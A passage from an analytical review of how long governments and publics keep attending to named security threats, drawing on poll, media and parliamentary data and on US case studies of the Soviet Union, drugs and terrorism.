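| It keeps its name but now searches freight for drugs | Alive | None |
| It moves whole into the interior ministry | Alive | Continues |
| A new transport police agency with wider duties absorbs it | Dead | Continues |

Agency counts can therefore overstate or understate accumulation. Lewis acknowledges that his share of dead agencies could be higher if he included those whose missions had changed beyond recognition. But the transfers have the opposite effect, and he says governments rarely give up an authority once they have it. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit 2021) treats these outcomes as separate, competing risks. For priority threats, the most useful evidence would be how many staff and how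 much money a government still assigns to an old threat, regardless of which part of the organization has them.

### When public attention also lasts

The case for accumulation rests mainly on what governments keep after the public has lost interest. But some issues hold public attention for many years. Goss and Lacombe (2024), in *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?*, call these "durable attention items". They studied gun control in the United States, which used to go through something like Downs's cycle after each notorious shooting.

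Goss and Lacombe collected letters to the editor about guns and gun laws from *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, *The Arizona Republic* and *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Most of their analysis uses 4,441 letters from 1980 to 2019. The number of letters jumped after prominent shootings and then dropped. To see how much interest remained between the jumps, they averaged the letter counts for the three years with the fewest letters in each decade.

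| Decade | Average letters per year in the three quietest years |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 4 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 19 |
| 1990s | 60 |
| 2000s | 46 |
| 2010s | 104 |

The quietest years of the 2010s produced more letters than the busiest years of the 1980s. Goss and Lacombe attribute the dip in the 2000s to the September 2001 attacks and the security fears that followed. Terrorism seems to have taken some of the attention, as Zhu's model of competing issues would predict, but the quiet-year average was still more than twice that of the 1980s.

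Polls show a similar change. For each year, Goss and Lacombe looked at one poll, usually from November, that asked the most-important-problem question. Guns appeared among the answers in only three of the 31 years from 1979 to 2009, but in eight of the 13 years from 2010 to 2022.

They argue that attention lasted because people repeatedly felt threatened and the issue became more partisan. Mass shootings became deadlier and more frequent. Many states also loosened their gun laws, which alarmed people who wanted stricter ones. As the parties moved apart on guns, supporters of regulation increasingly blamed Republicans, so each new shooting or law gave a large group of partisans a reason to write.

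Letters for regulation had already risen by 2010, when the five main national advocacy groups had combined budgets of about $12 million, flat for at least five years. By 2019 the movement's budgets had reached $162 million. The constituency therefore grew out of the attention at first, although letters kept increasing after the new groups arrived, and the groups probably contributed to that increase.

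The letters are an imperfect measure because editors choose which ones to print. Still, the trend appears in all four newspapers, though it is weaker in Atlanta, and Goss and Lacombe found no increase in the total number of letters published when they did spot checks. A bigger limitation is that they studied only one issue, and chose it because attention to it had lasted. Other issues may have faded despite recurring threats and partisan conflict.

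If their explanation is right, repeated attacks alone may not keep a security threat on the public agenda. Terrorism and cyberattacks recur, but a threat that both parties take equally seriously lacks the partisan conflict that helped sustain interest in guns.

Laws can also change while attention to a threat lasts. From the mid-to-late 2000s, while letters about guns were increasing, twenty-three states stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed weapon. In 2022 Congress passed its first significant new gun law in nearly thirty years. A forecaster who expects a threat to stay in the news for a decade should therefore be less confident that the laws made for it will remain in their original form.

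## How long the public and politicians attend to an issue

The two views disagree about how fast attention fades. On the first view, people should tire of a leading threat, or turn to another one, within a few years. The second view could hold even if the public lost interest, because offices and laws would remain, but it would be stronger if some people kept paying attention to old threats. Researchers have measured attention in polls, newspapers, parliamentary questions and presidential speeches, and have found that it lasts anywhere from one day to several decades. Much of that variation comes from how broadly they define an issue and how high it must rank to count.

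### What the most-important-problem question measures

The longest records of public attention come from the most-important-problem question, which pollsters have asked Americans since 1939. The wording varies between countries. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) uses a monthly poll in which about a thousand British adults name the most important issue facing the country "today", and a German survey in which respondents may name only one political problem. Spanish pollsters accept up to three answers (Tamayo and Carrillo, 2005, *La formación de la agenda pública*).

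In all three countries people answer in their own words, so they can name new threats that the pollster hadn't thought of. But the question measures how a problem compares with others much more than how worried people are. Suppose that everyone in the invented country is as afraid of railway sabotage as last year, but food prices have doubled. If the poll accepts one answer, the share naming sabotage might drop from 30% to 10%. If it accepts three, many people would name both problems, and the share would fall much less. Concern can therefore look more changeable in a country whose poll accepts one answer than in one whose poll accepts three, even if the two publics think alike.

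National totals also hide differences between groups. Cavari and Freedman examined individual answers in the United States and Israel and found that social background explains some of the variation in people's economic and foreign policy priorities. A threat could stay at 15% because the same group always names it and no one else does.

Answers to the question also lag behind news coverage. In *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting*, Stone and McCombs (1981) used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that the media take two to six months to make a topic one of the public's top few concerns. A scare that leaves the news after three weeks may therefore never appear in the polls.

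### Whether issues turn over faster than they used to

In 1995 Zhu and a fellow communication researcher, Maxwell McCombs, applied survival analysis to the answers Americans gave between 1954 and 1994. They counted an issue as surviving for as long as the share of people naming it stayed above a threshold, as Camargo and colleagues explain. McCombs and Zhu found that issues turned over faster by the 1990s than in the 1950s, and that people had spread their attention more widely.

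If the public's attention has kept moving between issues faster and faster, forecasts based on old cases will probably overestimate how long a threat that a government names today will hold that attention.

Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick updated the work in 2018 and also found a more divided agenda but, unlike the earlier work, little change in turnover. In *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), which covers 1975 to 2014, they argue that Americans now agree less about the country's main problems than they did in the heyday of broadcast news. A public can be divided in this way without shifting its attention quickly, if each group stays with its own concern.

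Edy and Meirick also objected to the method, because "issues, unlike patients, can come back after mortality". Suppose that railway sabotage is on the public agenda for four spells of three years each, with a one-year gap between spells. The survival curve drops to zero after year three, even though the issue was on the agenda for twelve of the fifteen years. The method correctly measures how long unbroken spells last, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the public has lost interest in a threat for good.

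The threshold causes a second problem, which Edy and Meirick's objection doesn't cover. If exactly 10% of the public named railway sabotage every month for years, and a pollster interviewed 1,000 people each month, chance alone would typically move the result by about one percentage point. With a threshold of 10%, the issue would be above it in about half the polls, and its measured spells would average two months even though opinion never changed. More frequent polling would make these false spells shorter. An analyst can reduce the problem by requiring an issue to stay below the threshold for several polls before counting it as gone.

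Averages over all issues can also hide the few that lead. Tamayo and Carrillo studied monthly Spanish polls from September 2000 to April 2004 and sorted about forty issues into four types. They measured how often each type appeared in the answers. They also added up the monthly percentages of people who named each issue and called the total its cumulative priority.

| Type of issue | Examples | Share of all appearances | Share of cumulative priority |
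|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | Unemployment, terrorism, crime | 18% | 69% |
| Intermittent | Housing, education, health care | 51% | 18% |
| New | Immigration, violence against women | 25% | 10% |
| Crisis or reaction to a policy | Mad cow disease, an oil spill from the tanker *Prestige* | 6% | 3% |

Five chronic issues took more than two-thirds of the public's attention. Only unemployment and terrorism were in contention for first place, and unemployment usually held it. The share of people naming unemployment was very steady, with a standard deviation of 4.9% of its average. Places from third down were much more contested. The intermittent issues fitted Downs's issue-attention cycle best. They made up half of all appearances but less than a fifth of the priority.

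An average that weighted every issue equally would be dominated by those minor, intermittent issues and would suggest that Spaniards changed their minds constantly, although the top of their list hardly moved. The Spanish record covers less than four years, however, so it can't show whether a chronic issue lasts ten. Tamayo and Carrillo also defined the types by stability and size, so it isn't surprising that chronic issues were stable and large, but their figures do show how few of these issues there were.

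### Measuring the whole agenda

Camargo and colleagues avoid survival rates and measure the agenda as a whole. Their first measure, the effective number of issues, describes how widely people spread their attention. If *p* is each issue's share of attention, the measure is 2 to the power *H*, where

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Four issues with equal shares give an effective number of four. If one issue takes nearly everything, the effective number is close to one.

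The second measure, which they call novelty, compares the new shares with the old ones:

Novelty = Σ *p*(new) × log₂ [*p*(new) / *p*(old)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how surprising the new agenda is to someone who knew the old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The Pedersen index is a simpler alternative that adds up the sizes of the changes in each issue's share of the agenda and halves the total.

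The table below applies these measures to an invented poll and two possible follow-up polls. In the first follow-up, the leading issues swap places. In the second, people who had named railway sabotage name housing instead, which had been a minor concern.

| | First poll | Leaders swap places | Housing surges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway sabotage | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Crop disease | 25% | 50% | 25% |
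| Unemployment | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Housing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Effective number of issues | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Pedersen index | | 25% | 25% |
| Novelty | | 0.25 | 0.34 |

For the first poll, *H* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75, and 2 to the power 1.75 is about 3.4. When the leaders swap places, novelty is 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.25. The Pedersen index is the same in both follow-up polls because a quarter of the public changed its answer each time. Novelty is higher when housing surges because its share triples from a low base.

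Neither measure identifies the leading issue. The effective number is 3.4 both before and after crop disease overtakes sabotage, although that change matters most to someone forecasting which issue will rank first. Novelty also has no finite value if an issue's old share was zero. Camargo and colleagues left out issues that pollsters introduced after 1990 in Britain and after 2012 in Germany. That keeps the list at about 16 issues but excludes any threat that first appeared later.

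In Britain, the effective number of issues rose from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. In Germany, it rose from about 9 in 2010 to 12 in 2014, then fell steeply in 2015, when migration became the dominant issue. Novelty had no lasting trend in either country's polls. Month-to-month novelty stayed roughly constant in *The Times* of London from 1947 to 2012 but rose slowly in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Camargo and colleagues suggest that people may always tend to think politics is more volatile than the measurements show.

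Counting Edy and Meirick's result for the United States, public attention became more dispersed in three countries but doesn't seem to have shifted faster in any of them. So old cases are probably still a fair guide to how quickly the public changes its mind.

The British polls also show that issues gain public attention at different speeds. The economy took two years, from 2007 to 2009, to become the most important issue, so novelty barely rose during the financial crisis. Defence and terrorism gained attention in short bursts, and novelty peaked after the Irish Republican Army's attacks of 1990–91 and the September 2001 attacks in the United States.

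### Long stability and sudden shifts

The theory of punctuated equilibrium describes this mixture of quiet periods and bursts. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed it in the early 1990s, argued that attention to an issue, and policy on it, stay nearly the same for long periods and then shift suddenly.

Researchers usually test the theory by calculating how much attention to each issue changes from year to year and plotting the changes together. If attention responded in proportion to many small pieces of news, the plot would look like a bell curve, and a change of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 16,000 observations. Real agendas have far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve. Walgrave and Vliegenthart (2010), in *Why are policy agendas punctuated?*, report that researchers have found this pattern in every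 country studied, in budgets, laws, party platforms and protest demonstrations.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart describe two mechanisms that can produce the pattern. One is friction. Leaders can attend to only a few important matters at a time, and procedures slow them down, so policy falls behind events until leaders have to catch up all at once. After a spectacular traffic accident, for example, ministers may look at the accident statistics and realize that their safety policy is years out of date.

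The other mechanism is a cascade, in which politicians copy each other. One member of parliament asks about the accident, and others take this as a sign that the problem is important and ask about it too. Cascades can also keep attention to an issue low, because politicians who see nobody else acting may conclude that nothing has changed. Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied parliamentary questions and nine news outlets in Belgium in the 1990s and found that both mechanisms contributed.

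If friction dominates, pressure for change builds up over time, so a threat that has ranked first for ten years should be more likely to lose its place than one that has ranked first for two. If cascades dominate, the shift can come at any time, and the chance of losing first place would be roughly the same every year. In both cases, a threat's recent ranking gives little warning of a sudden shift, because the year before one is typically uneventful. The theory gives no estimate of how long the quiet periods last.

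Yildirim (2022), in *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda*, tested the theory on nearly a million Americans' answers to the most-important-problem question from 1939 to 2015. Punctuations were more severe and more frequent in the public's priorities than in institutional agendas. This would be surprising if procedures were the main cause of punctuations, because people can change their priorities without going through a formal procedure. Yildirim points instead to the limits of human attention.

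Part of the difference may arise because the poll question lets people name only one problem. They have to drop an old threat to name a new one, whereas a parliament can hold hearings on both. Still, Yildirim's result is a reason to expect a threat to lose first place in the polls more abruptly than it loses its place in government business.

### From days of news to decades of speeches

Attention is shortest in the news. In *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time*, An and Kwak (2017) used a Google service that indexed news from 196 countries between March and October 2016 to count how many days in a row a topic stayed among a country's ten most covered. The median was one day and the average was 2.38 days. Some topics lasted much longer, such as terrorism in Syria (104 days) and football in Germany (131 days).

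An and Kwak found that 69% of these spells lasted only one day, and concluded that a topic in today's top ten has a 31% chance of being there tomorrow. That is right for a topic that entered the list today, but many topics on the list are partway through a longer spell. If spells average 2.38 days, then 1 in 2.38 topic-days, or 42%, is the last day of a spell. A topic picked at random from today's list therefore has about a 58% chance of being there tomorrow, nearly twice An and Kwak's figure.

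A forecaster would make the same mistake by applying the survival rate of newly named threats to a threat that has topped the list for years.

Coverage of some topics also rose again after it had fallen. An and Kwak grouped nearly 34,000 country-topic pairs by how coverage rose and fell over the seven months. About 76% had a sharp peak and a fast decline, sometimes with a later peak. Another 17% held attention for several days at a time, and 4% had many sharp peaks. Only 2% received constant coverage.

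Presidents change the subject much more slowly. *The Shifting Attention of Political Leaders* (Calvo-González, Eizmendi and Reyes, 2023) analyzed 933 annual speeches by presidents of ten Latin American countries between 1819 and 2021. An algorithm grouped words into 25 themes based on which ones tended to occur together. Only six themes ever exceeded 20% of the content in any decade, and together those six made up 77% of the content on average.

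War and patriotism, together with public administration, made up roughly 70% of the speeches until the 1870s. Infrastructure then grew in importance and peaked in the 1940s. Rights and social justice were prominent from 1940 to 1980, and talk of economic development increased sharply from the 1950s. Social protection, such as health care and help for the poor, rose in the 1990s and took up over 40% of the content from 2000 to 2021. The main themes typically outlasted several presidents.

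These figures make presidential attention look steadier than it was. Calvo-González and colleagues averaged the speeches by decade, which hides changes from year to year, and they pooled ten countries whose priorities may have shifted at different times. The themes are also broad. A Peruvian speech of 1835 about a battle and a Venezuelan speech of 1850 about domestic rebels both score high on war and patriotism, so a country could have replaced its main enemy every five years in the nineteenth century without affecting this measure.

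Estimates therefore range from days to decades partly because they use different units of analysis. In the invented country, a bomb on the northern line might be in the news for three days, while railway sabotage stays among the public's main concerns for four years and security remains a theme of the prime minister's speeches for forty, though all three durations describe the same events. Anyone estimating how long a threat will last should first decide whether the threat is the bomb, the sabotage or insecurity in general. Official threat lists mostly use categories of intermediate breadth, such as terrorism, so a few days is too short an estimate for them and many decades is probably too long.

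### Whether attention follows the problem

Downs thought the public could lose interest in a problem that was still largely unsolved. If he was right, the state of the problem should have little effect on how long attention lasts. Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues (2022), in *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, tested whether politicians respond to official figures. They matched 17 indicators, such as the unemployment rate, the crime rate and the number of asylum seekers, with more than 220,000 parliamentary questions from seven countries between 1960 and 2015. For each issue, they calculated its share of all questions asked in a year.

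Politicians asked more questions about a problem when it was severe, when it was getting worse and when their country was doing worse than the other countries. The effects were modest. A rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased the issue's share of questions by 0.04 percentage points. A typical difference in the unemployment rate changed that share by 0.18 points, compared with an average share of 1.88% per issue.

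Politicians' attention rose in the same year that an indicator got worse, but it didn't change detectably when the indicator improved. A lower level of the problem does reduce attention in later years. This delay helps explain how a threat can stay on the agenda for a while after the danger has eased.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how fast attention decays. In Kristensen and colleagues' model, an issue's share of questions moves each year about 58% of the way back to the level that the indicators would predict. If a scandal pushed an issue from its normal 2% of questions to 6%, although the problem itself was no worse, its share would fall to about 3.7% after a year.

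| Years after the peak | Share of questions | Part of the extra attention that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 42% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 1% |

More than half of the extra attention is gone after one year, and over 80% after two. These figures are averages over very different issues. The statistical method tends to overstate how fast attention fades when each series covers only a few decades, so the true rate is probably a little slower. Attention returns to the issue's usual level in that country, which may be high or low, rather than falling to zero.

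If the problem gets worse and stays worse, the extra attention lasts. The same model implies that if an indicator moved permanently from the best level in any of the seven countries to the worst, the issue's share of questions would rise by about 1.7 percentage points in the long run, nearly doubling the attention an average issue receives.

These results may not apply to security threats, because none of the 17 indicators measures a foreign enemy. The closest are crime and asylum. Governments regularly publish an unemployment rate, but they have no comparable figure for the danger from foreign spies. One of John Kingdon's interviewees told him that "it helps for a problem to be countable". Without an agreed number, politicians may have to rely on attacks, leaks and expert warnings, and attention to the threat could follow those events more closely than the danger itself.

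Politicians responded to the severity of every kind of problem in the study, but they responded clearly to changes in severity only when the problem affected many people, had severe effects, was part of everyday life or was one people generally agreed about. A threat that few citizens experience could get worse for years without attracting more questions in parliament.

### What the time scales mean for the two views

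The first view is probably right about sudden alarms. If one attack pushes a threat to the top of the agenda and nothing similar follows, most of the extra attention in parliament should be gone within two years. A forecast that the threat will still be the public's top concern after five years would need other support, such as repeated attacks or a visibly worsening danger.

The evidence that another threat must then take its place is weaker. Zhu modeled public attention as a zero-sum game, but thirty years later, in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) call it an unsettled question whether issues mainly compete for attention or help each other. Their study covers American polls from 1958 to 2020.

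The level to which attention returns gives the second view some support. Attention to most issues falls back to a low level, but for a few, like unemployment in Spain, the usual level is high enough to keep them first or second for years. The rising effective number of issues in Britain also fits this view, since Britons spread their attention more evenly over the same 16 issues instead of dropping some. But this measure leaves out issues that pollsters introduced after 1990, so it can't show whether new threats joined the old ones or replaced them.

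In a threat's first year on the agenda, a forecaster usually can't tell whether public attention will fade, as it did with mad cow disease, or last, as it has with unemployment. Tamayo and Carrillo note that issues can move from one type to another, and they still classed immigration as new in Spain in the early 2000s.

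## The Soviet Union, drugs and terrorism as leading American threats

Averages over many issues can't show what happens to one leading threat after a government names it, so this section examines three American cases, each with dated official designations, a long run of polls and a set of agencies. The United States named the Soviet Union as its main adversary in the late 1940s, drugs as a leading enemy in 1971 and terrorism in 2001. Almost no Americans now name any of the three as the country's most important problem, but the government still has agencies it created to deal with each.

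### The Soviet Union, 1947 to 1991

President Harry Truman first publicly designated the Soviet Union a leading threat in March 1947, though he didn't mention it by name. He asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and said the United States should support free peoples against armed minorities and outside pressure. This policy became known as the Truman Doctrine.

In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman told his secretaries of state and defense to reexamine American objectives in light of Soviet nuclear weapons. His order appears at the start of Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*. That April, officials finished NSC-68, a secret paper that named the Soviet Union as a threat. They concluded that Soviet bombs had "greatly intensified" a threat that Truman had already accepted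 in an earlier paper, according to the text that the historian KC Johnson reprints.

NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975, so a scholar listing public designations in 1960 would have missed it. Defense spending was easier to see, and the military buildup that NSC-68 prescribed tripled it in the early 1950s, according to the American Social History Project's *National Security Council Report 68 (Excerpt)*. In 1947, Truman's government had also created the National Security Council, the Central Intelligence Agency and the organization that became the Department of Defense.

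The Soviet Union then stayed at the center of American defense planning for four decades. Public opinion was much less steady, especially in the early 1970s, during the arms treaties and friendlier relations known as détente. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith collected several pollsters' results in *The Polls*.

| Year | Rated the Soviet Union unfavorably | Said the country spent too little on the military |
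|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 89% | no figure |
| 1966 | 63% | no figure |
| 1973 | 30% | 12% |
| 1977 | 48% | 25% |
| 1980 | 73% | 60% |
| 1982 | 61% | 31% |

Hostility toward the Soviet Union fell by two-thirds between 1953 and July 1973, then more than doubled by January 1980. Other polls measured fear rather than dislike by asking how much people worried about the threat of communism. On Smith's scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (a great deal), the score was 86 in 1964, 67 in 1971 and 74 in 1976. Détente seems to have made Americans like the Soviet Union more without stopping most of them from worrying about communism.

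Whether the Soviet Union ranked first throughout depends on how one classifies the Vietnam War. By 1978, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1978 Chicago Council Survey*, the Soviet Union had "replaced Vietnam as the central preoccupation of American foreign policy". If Vietnam counts as a separate threat, the Soviet Union ranked first in two periods, with Vietnam in between. But the United States fought in Vietnam to contain communism, so if communism is counted as the threat, it ranked first without interruption.

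After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter said his opinion of the Russians had "changed most drastically", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Anti-Soviet swing in US*. The share of Americans who thought the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world and would risk a major war to do it rose from 18% in late 1979 to 39% by February 1980.

The alarm didn't last long. Support for more military spending doubled between 1978 and 1980, but by 1982 it was almost back to where it started. Smith's *Red in the Morning* reports that it was 15% in 1985. Yet military spending rose 39% after inflation between 1979 and 1985, from 4.9% of gross national product to 6.6%. Smith thinks people stopped asking for more because they could see that the government had already spent it. Two or three years of increased public support therefore helped start a buildup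 that continued for at least three years after that support had faded.

Smith also notes that foreign affairs never dominated the public agenda in these years as they had in the 1940s and 1950s, and answers to the most-important-problem question confirm this. In October 1982, 3% of Americans named fear of war or international tensions and 61% named unemployment, according to the table *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*. Fear of war reached 27% in January 1985, when 20% named unemployment and 11% named inflation and taxes. Fear of war then ranked above each economic problem but below the economy as a whole. It's also an imperfect measure of fear of the Soviet Union, because some who gave this answer may have been more afraid of the arms race. Over the same period, growing numbers of Americans wanted a major effort to improve relations with Moscow.

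Fear of war was still at 23% in April 1987 but fell to 5% by September 1988. In between, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. In June 1989, with the Berlin Wall still standing, two-thirds of Americans rejected the idea that communism was dying out, according to an essay from the National Archives. The public seems to have stopped worrying because relations improved. The government kept planning for a Soviet war until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

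### Almost ten years without a successor

The order of events suggests that no new threat displaced the Soviet Union as a public concern. Fear of war had collapsed by September 1988. Newspapers greatly increased their coverage of drugs only in the summer of 1989, and Iraq invaded Kuwait a year after that. Unemployment didn't displace it either, since the share of people naming unemployment also fell, from 13% to 9%. This is a problem for Zhu's model, in which concern about an issue can fall only if people shift to other issues. The model could still hold if concern was rising about something missing from the visible part of the table, such as the budget deficit.

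Americans soon had other worries. Drugs came first in 1989, and in August 1994, 52% named crime or violence. Crime was already falling by then, and Mueller (2003) notes in *Blip or Step Function?* that fear of crime rose notably in the mid-1990s despite a pronounced decline in the statistics. This fits his earlier claim that people always find enough to worry about, but the new worries were domestic and gave the armed forces nothing to plan for.

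After the Soviet Union collapsed, security officials had no single threat to replace it. In 2003 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, produced a report on alternative security strategies. According to its foreword, the country had lacked a consistent and widely supported security strategy since the Berlin Wall fell. Woolsey's jungle full of snakes and Huntington's complaint about a missing purpose support the same conclusion. Almost ten years passed between the Soviet collapse and the attacks of September 2001, so a forecaster who expected a replacement within five years would have been wrong.

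The United States dismantled only part of its security apparatus after the Soviet Union collapsed. Defense spending fell to about 3% of the economy by 2000, roughly half its share in the mid-1980s, and the government moved its information and arms control agencies into the State Department. But it kept the National Security Council, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Defense and a large nuclear arsenal. The United States spent between $5.5 trillion and $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to an estimate in *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010). The Soviet Union had prompted most of that spending, yet it was still going on two decades later, as Mueller complains. He thinks the weapons were never of much use, though many strategists disagree.

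### Drugs

Richard Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one" in June 1971 and created a White House office to deal with it. The Drug Enforcement Administration followed in 1973. In April 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a directive that named drug trafficking a threat to national security, which gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies a larger role in what had mostly been police work. In 1988 Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy.

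Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one," but neither he nor Reagan put drugs ahead of the Soviet Union in defense planning. Drugs did reach first place in the polls. Public concern began to rise when crack, a cheap form of cocaine, spread in the mid-1980s. In a 1986 Gallup poll, 42% of Americans said crack or another form of cocaine was the most serious drug problem for society, compared with 34% who said alcohol.

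By May 1989, 27% of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem, more than named any other issue. That August, shortly before publishing the administration's drug strategy, the first drug czar, William Bennett, said a similar poll showed that the public had given officials "a very clear sense of direction" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). President George H. W. Bush gave a televised speech about the strategy in early September, and in a poll a few days later 63% named drugs as the top problem. Major newspapers, news magazines and wire services had quadrupled their drug coverage since June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *63% Call Drugs Nation's Biggest Problem*. Officials, reporters and the public were responding to each other, much as Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner described in the case of crime.

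Drugs ranked first for about a year, from May 1989 through April 1990, according to Gallup. Reason's *Reality Check* (1990) reported that in polling by *The New York Times* and CBS News, the share naming drugs fell from 64% in September 1989 to 10% a year later.

The drug problem itself can't have shrunk as much as the poll numbers, which fell 84%. The best news Bennett had was that 27% fewer emergency-room patients mentioned cocaine in early 1990 than in the third quarter of 1989. Reason, a magazine that opposed the drug war, replied that the sample of hospitals wasn't representative.

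Drugs were also competing for attention with the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, the three issues in Zhu's study, which were all prominent between mid-1990 and early 1991. But drugs had already lost first place when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so the war can't have displaced them.

Infrequent polling can hide how high concern peaked. A Bureau of Justice Statistics table with roughly one poll a year shows concern about drugs peaking at 27% in May 1989. It omits a poll from four months later, when concern reached 63%. By July 1990 concern was down to 18%, a fall of more than two-thirds in ten months, but the table shows a fall of only a third. The table also shows a second rise, to 17% in January 1997, though more people named crime that month (23%).

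After 2000 the public mostly stopped naming drugs. An average of 1% named them from 2007 to 2016, while annual overdose deaths rose from about 36,000 to more than 63,000. In October 2016, 65% still told Gallup that the country's drug problem was extremely or very serious, down from 83% in 2000. The share who said the same about their own area was 32%, close to the typical level of about 30% since 2000. Local experience of drugs barely changed, so it probably doesn't explain why drugs dropped off the national agenda. Gallup suggests that the cause was less attention from the press and the federal government.

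Although concern about drugs collapsed in the polls, the federal drug-control budget grew from about $10 billion in 1990 to over $40 billion in 2023, nearly doubling after inflation. Part of the increase reflects changes in what officials count, and much of it pays for treatment.

In 2025 drugs returned as a leading threat, this time labeled as terrorism. In January President Donald Trump ordered officials to prepare to list drug cartels as foreign terrorist organizations, and in February the State Department listed eight criminal groups, six of them Mexican cartels. Intelligence officials moved cartels to the front of their annual threat assessment, and from September the military attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs. The government could act quickly in part because it already had a drug enforcement agency, a drug policy office and terrorism laws that it could apply to cartels.

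Public concern about drugs didn't revive along with the government's. In the monthly results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* from March to September 2026, drugs never got above 1%. The revival therefore looks very different from 1989, when the press and the public were at least as alarmed as the government. It's also debatable whether this is the same threat. Nixon was talking about Americans who used drugs, Reagan's directive was about trafficking, and the 2025 orders were about armed groups. The threat has been on official lists for over half a century if it is defined as "drugs", but for less than two years if it is defined as "cartels as terrorists".

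### Terrorism

In a Gallup poll taken September 7–10, 2001, less than 0.5% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. In October, after the September 11 attacks, 46% did.

Congress authorized military force within days of the September 11 attacks. The government set out the full designation of terrorism as a leading threat a year later, in the national security strategy of September 2002. The George W. Bush administration wrote that "the enemy is terrorism" in the strategy's chapter *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism* (White House, 2002), and called the struggle different from any other war in American history. PBS (2002) reported that fighting terrorism would replace deterrence and containment, the military priorities of the Cold War.

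The same chapter describes the largest government reorganization since Truman, which included a new Department of Homeland Security, a new military command and "a fundamental reordering of the FBI". The administration also promised that these changes would be useful even without terrorists. Emergency managers would deal better with all hazards, hospitals with all infectious diseases, and border officers with ordinary travelers. That gave the new department reasons to exist that didn't depend on fear of terrorism, which probably made it harder to abolish.

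By the time the strategy came out, the public no longer ranked terrorism first. The figures below come mostly from Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) and Riffkin's *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem* (2015).

| Date | Named terrorism | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 7–10, 2001 | under 0.5% | |
| October 2001 | 46% | Attacks on New York and Washington |
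| September 2002 | 19% | The economy now ranked first |
| 2004 | up to 19% | Train bombings in Madrid |
| 2005 | 17% | Train and bus bombings in London |
| September 2006 | 11% | |
| January 2010 | 8% | A man failed to blow up an airliner near Detroit |
| August 2010 | 1% | |
| November 2015 | 3% | |
| December 2015 | 16% | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino |
| January 2016 | 9% | |
| August 2026 | under 0.5% | |

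Terrorism led for less than a year, about as long as drugs had, but it faded more slowly. A year after the peak, mentions of terrorism were at 41% of their peak level (19, down from 46), compared with 16% for drugs. The parliamentary questions that Kristensen and colleagues studied imply a similar drop in the first year, but they also imply that almost nothing is left of a burst of attention after five years. Terrorism was still at 24% of its peak after five years.

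New attacks explain much of the difference. Americans' concern about terrorism jumped temporarily after the Madrid attack and again after the London attack, even though both took place in Europe. Of the attacks and mass shootings that Gallup reviewed, only the September 11 attacks raised concern for more than a short time.

Terrorism's spell in first place in December 2015 was the shortest of all. Riffkin's *Government, Economy Return as Most Important U.S. Problems* reported that the government and the economy were back on top by early January. Terrorism may not even have led in December. It got 16%, against 9% for the economy in general, but 21% of people named an economic problem of some kind. Terrorism therefore came second if all the economic answers are grouped into one category, as answers about terrorism naturally are.

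The Iraq war and then the economy took terrorism's place in the polls. Iraq was the most common answer from 2003 to early 2008, but it is doubtful that it replaced terrorism as a concern, because the Bush administration presented the war as part of the fight against terrorism. The economy replaced it more clearly. In 2010 Gallup suggested that economic worries were crowding out most other issues, and also pointed to the absence of major attacks on American soil. Both were true at the same time, so we can't tell from the polls which mattered more.

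Americans still took terrorism seriously. Around the time in 2010 when only 1% named it as the top problem, 75% of people given a list of issues by Gallup said terrorism would be extremely or very important to their vote. The share calling international terrorism a critical threat to the country was 82% in 2004, 84% in 2015 and 71% in 2024, according to Gallup's *Terrorism*. Over those two decades, terrorism almost disappeared from answers to the open question about the top problem, while the share calling it a critical threat fell by 11 points. The two questions can therefore be used to support opposite conclusions about whether Americans forget threats.

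### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

Officials kept terrorism first for much longer, about sixteen years. That period ended on January 19, 2018, when the Department of Defense published the *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), the unclassified part of a new strategy. Its introduction explicitly puts competition between states ahead of terrorism as the country's main security concern. China and Russia became the department's principal priorities.

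The exact length is less certain than a single date makes it seem, because officials had presumably changed their minds some time before January 2018, when they said so most plainly in print. The White House had already called China and Russia "revisionist powers" in its own strategy the month before. The Congressional Research Service notes that the January strategy was the first of its kind that Congress had required, so there is no previous edition in the series to compare it with.

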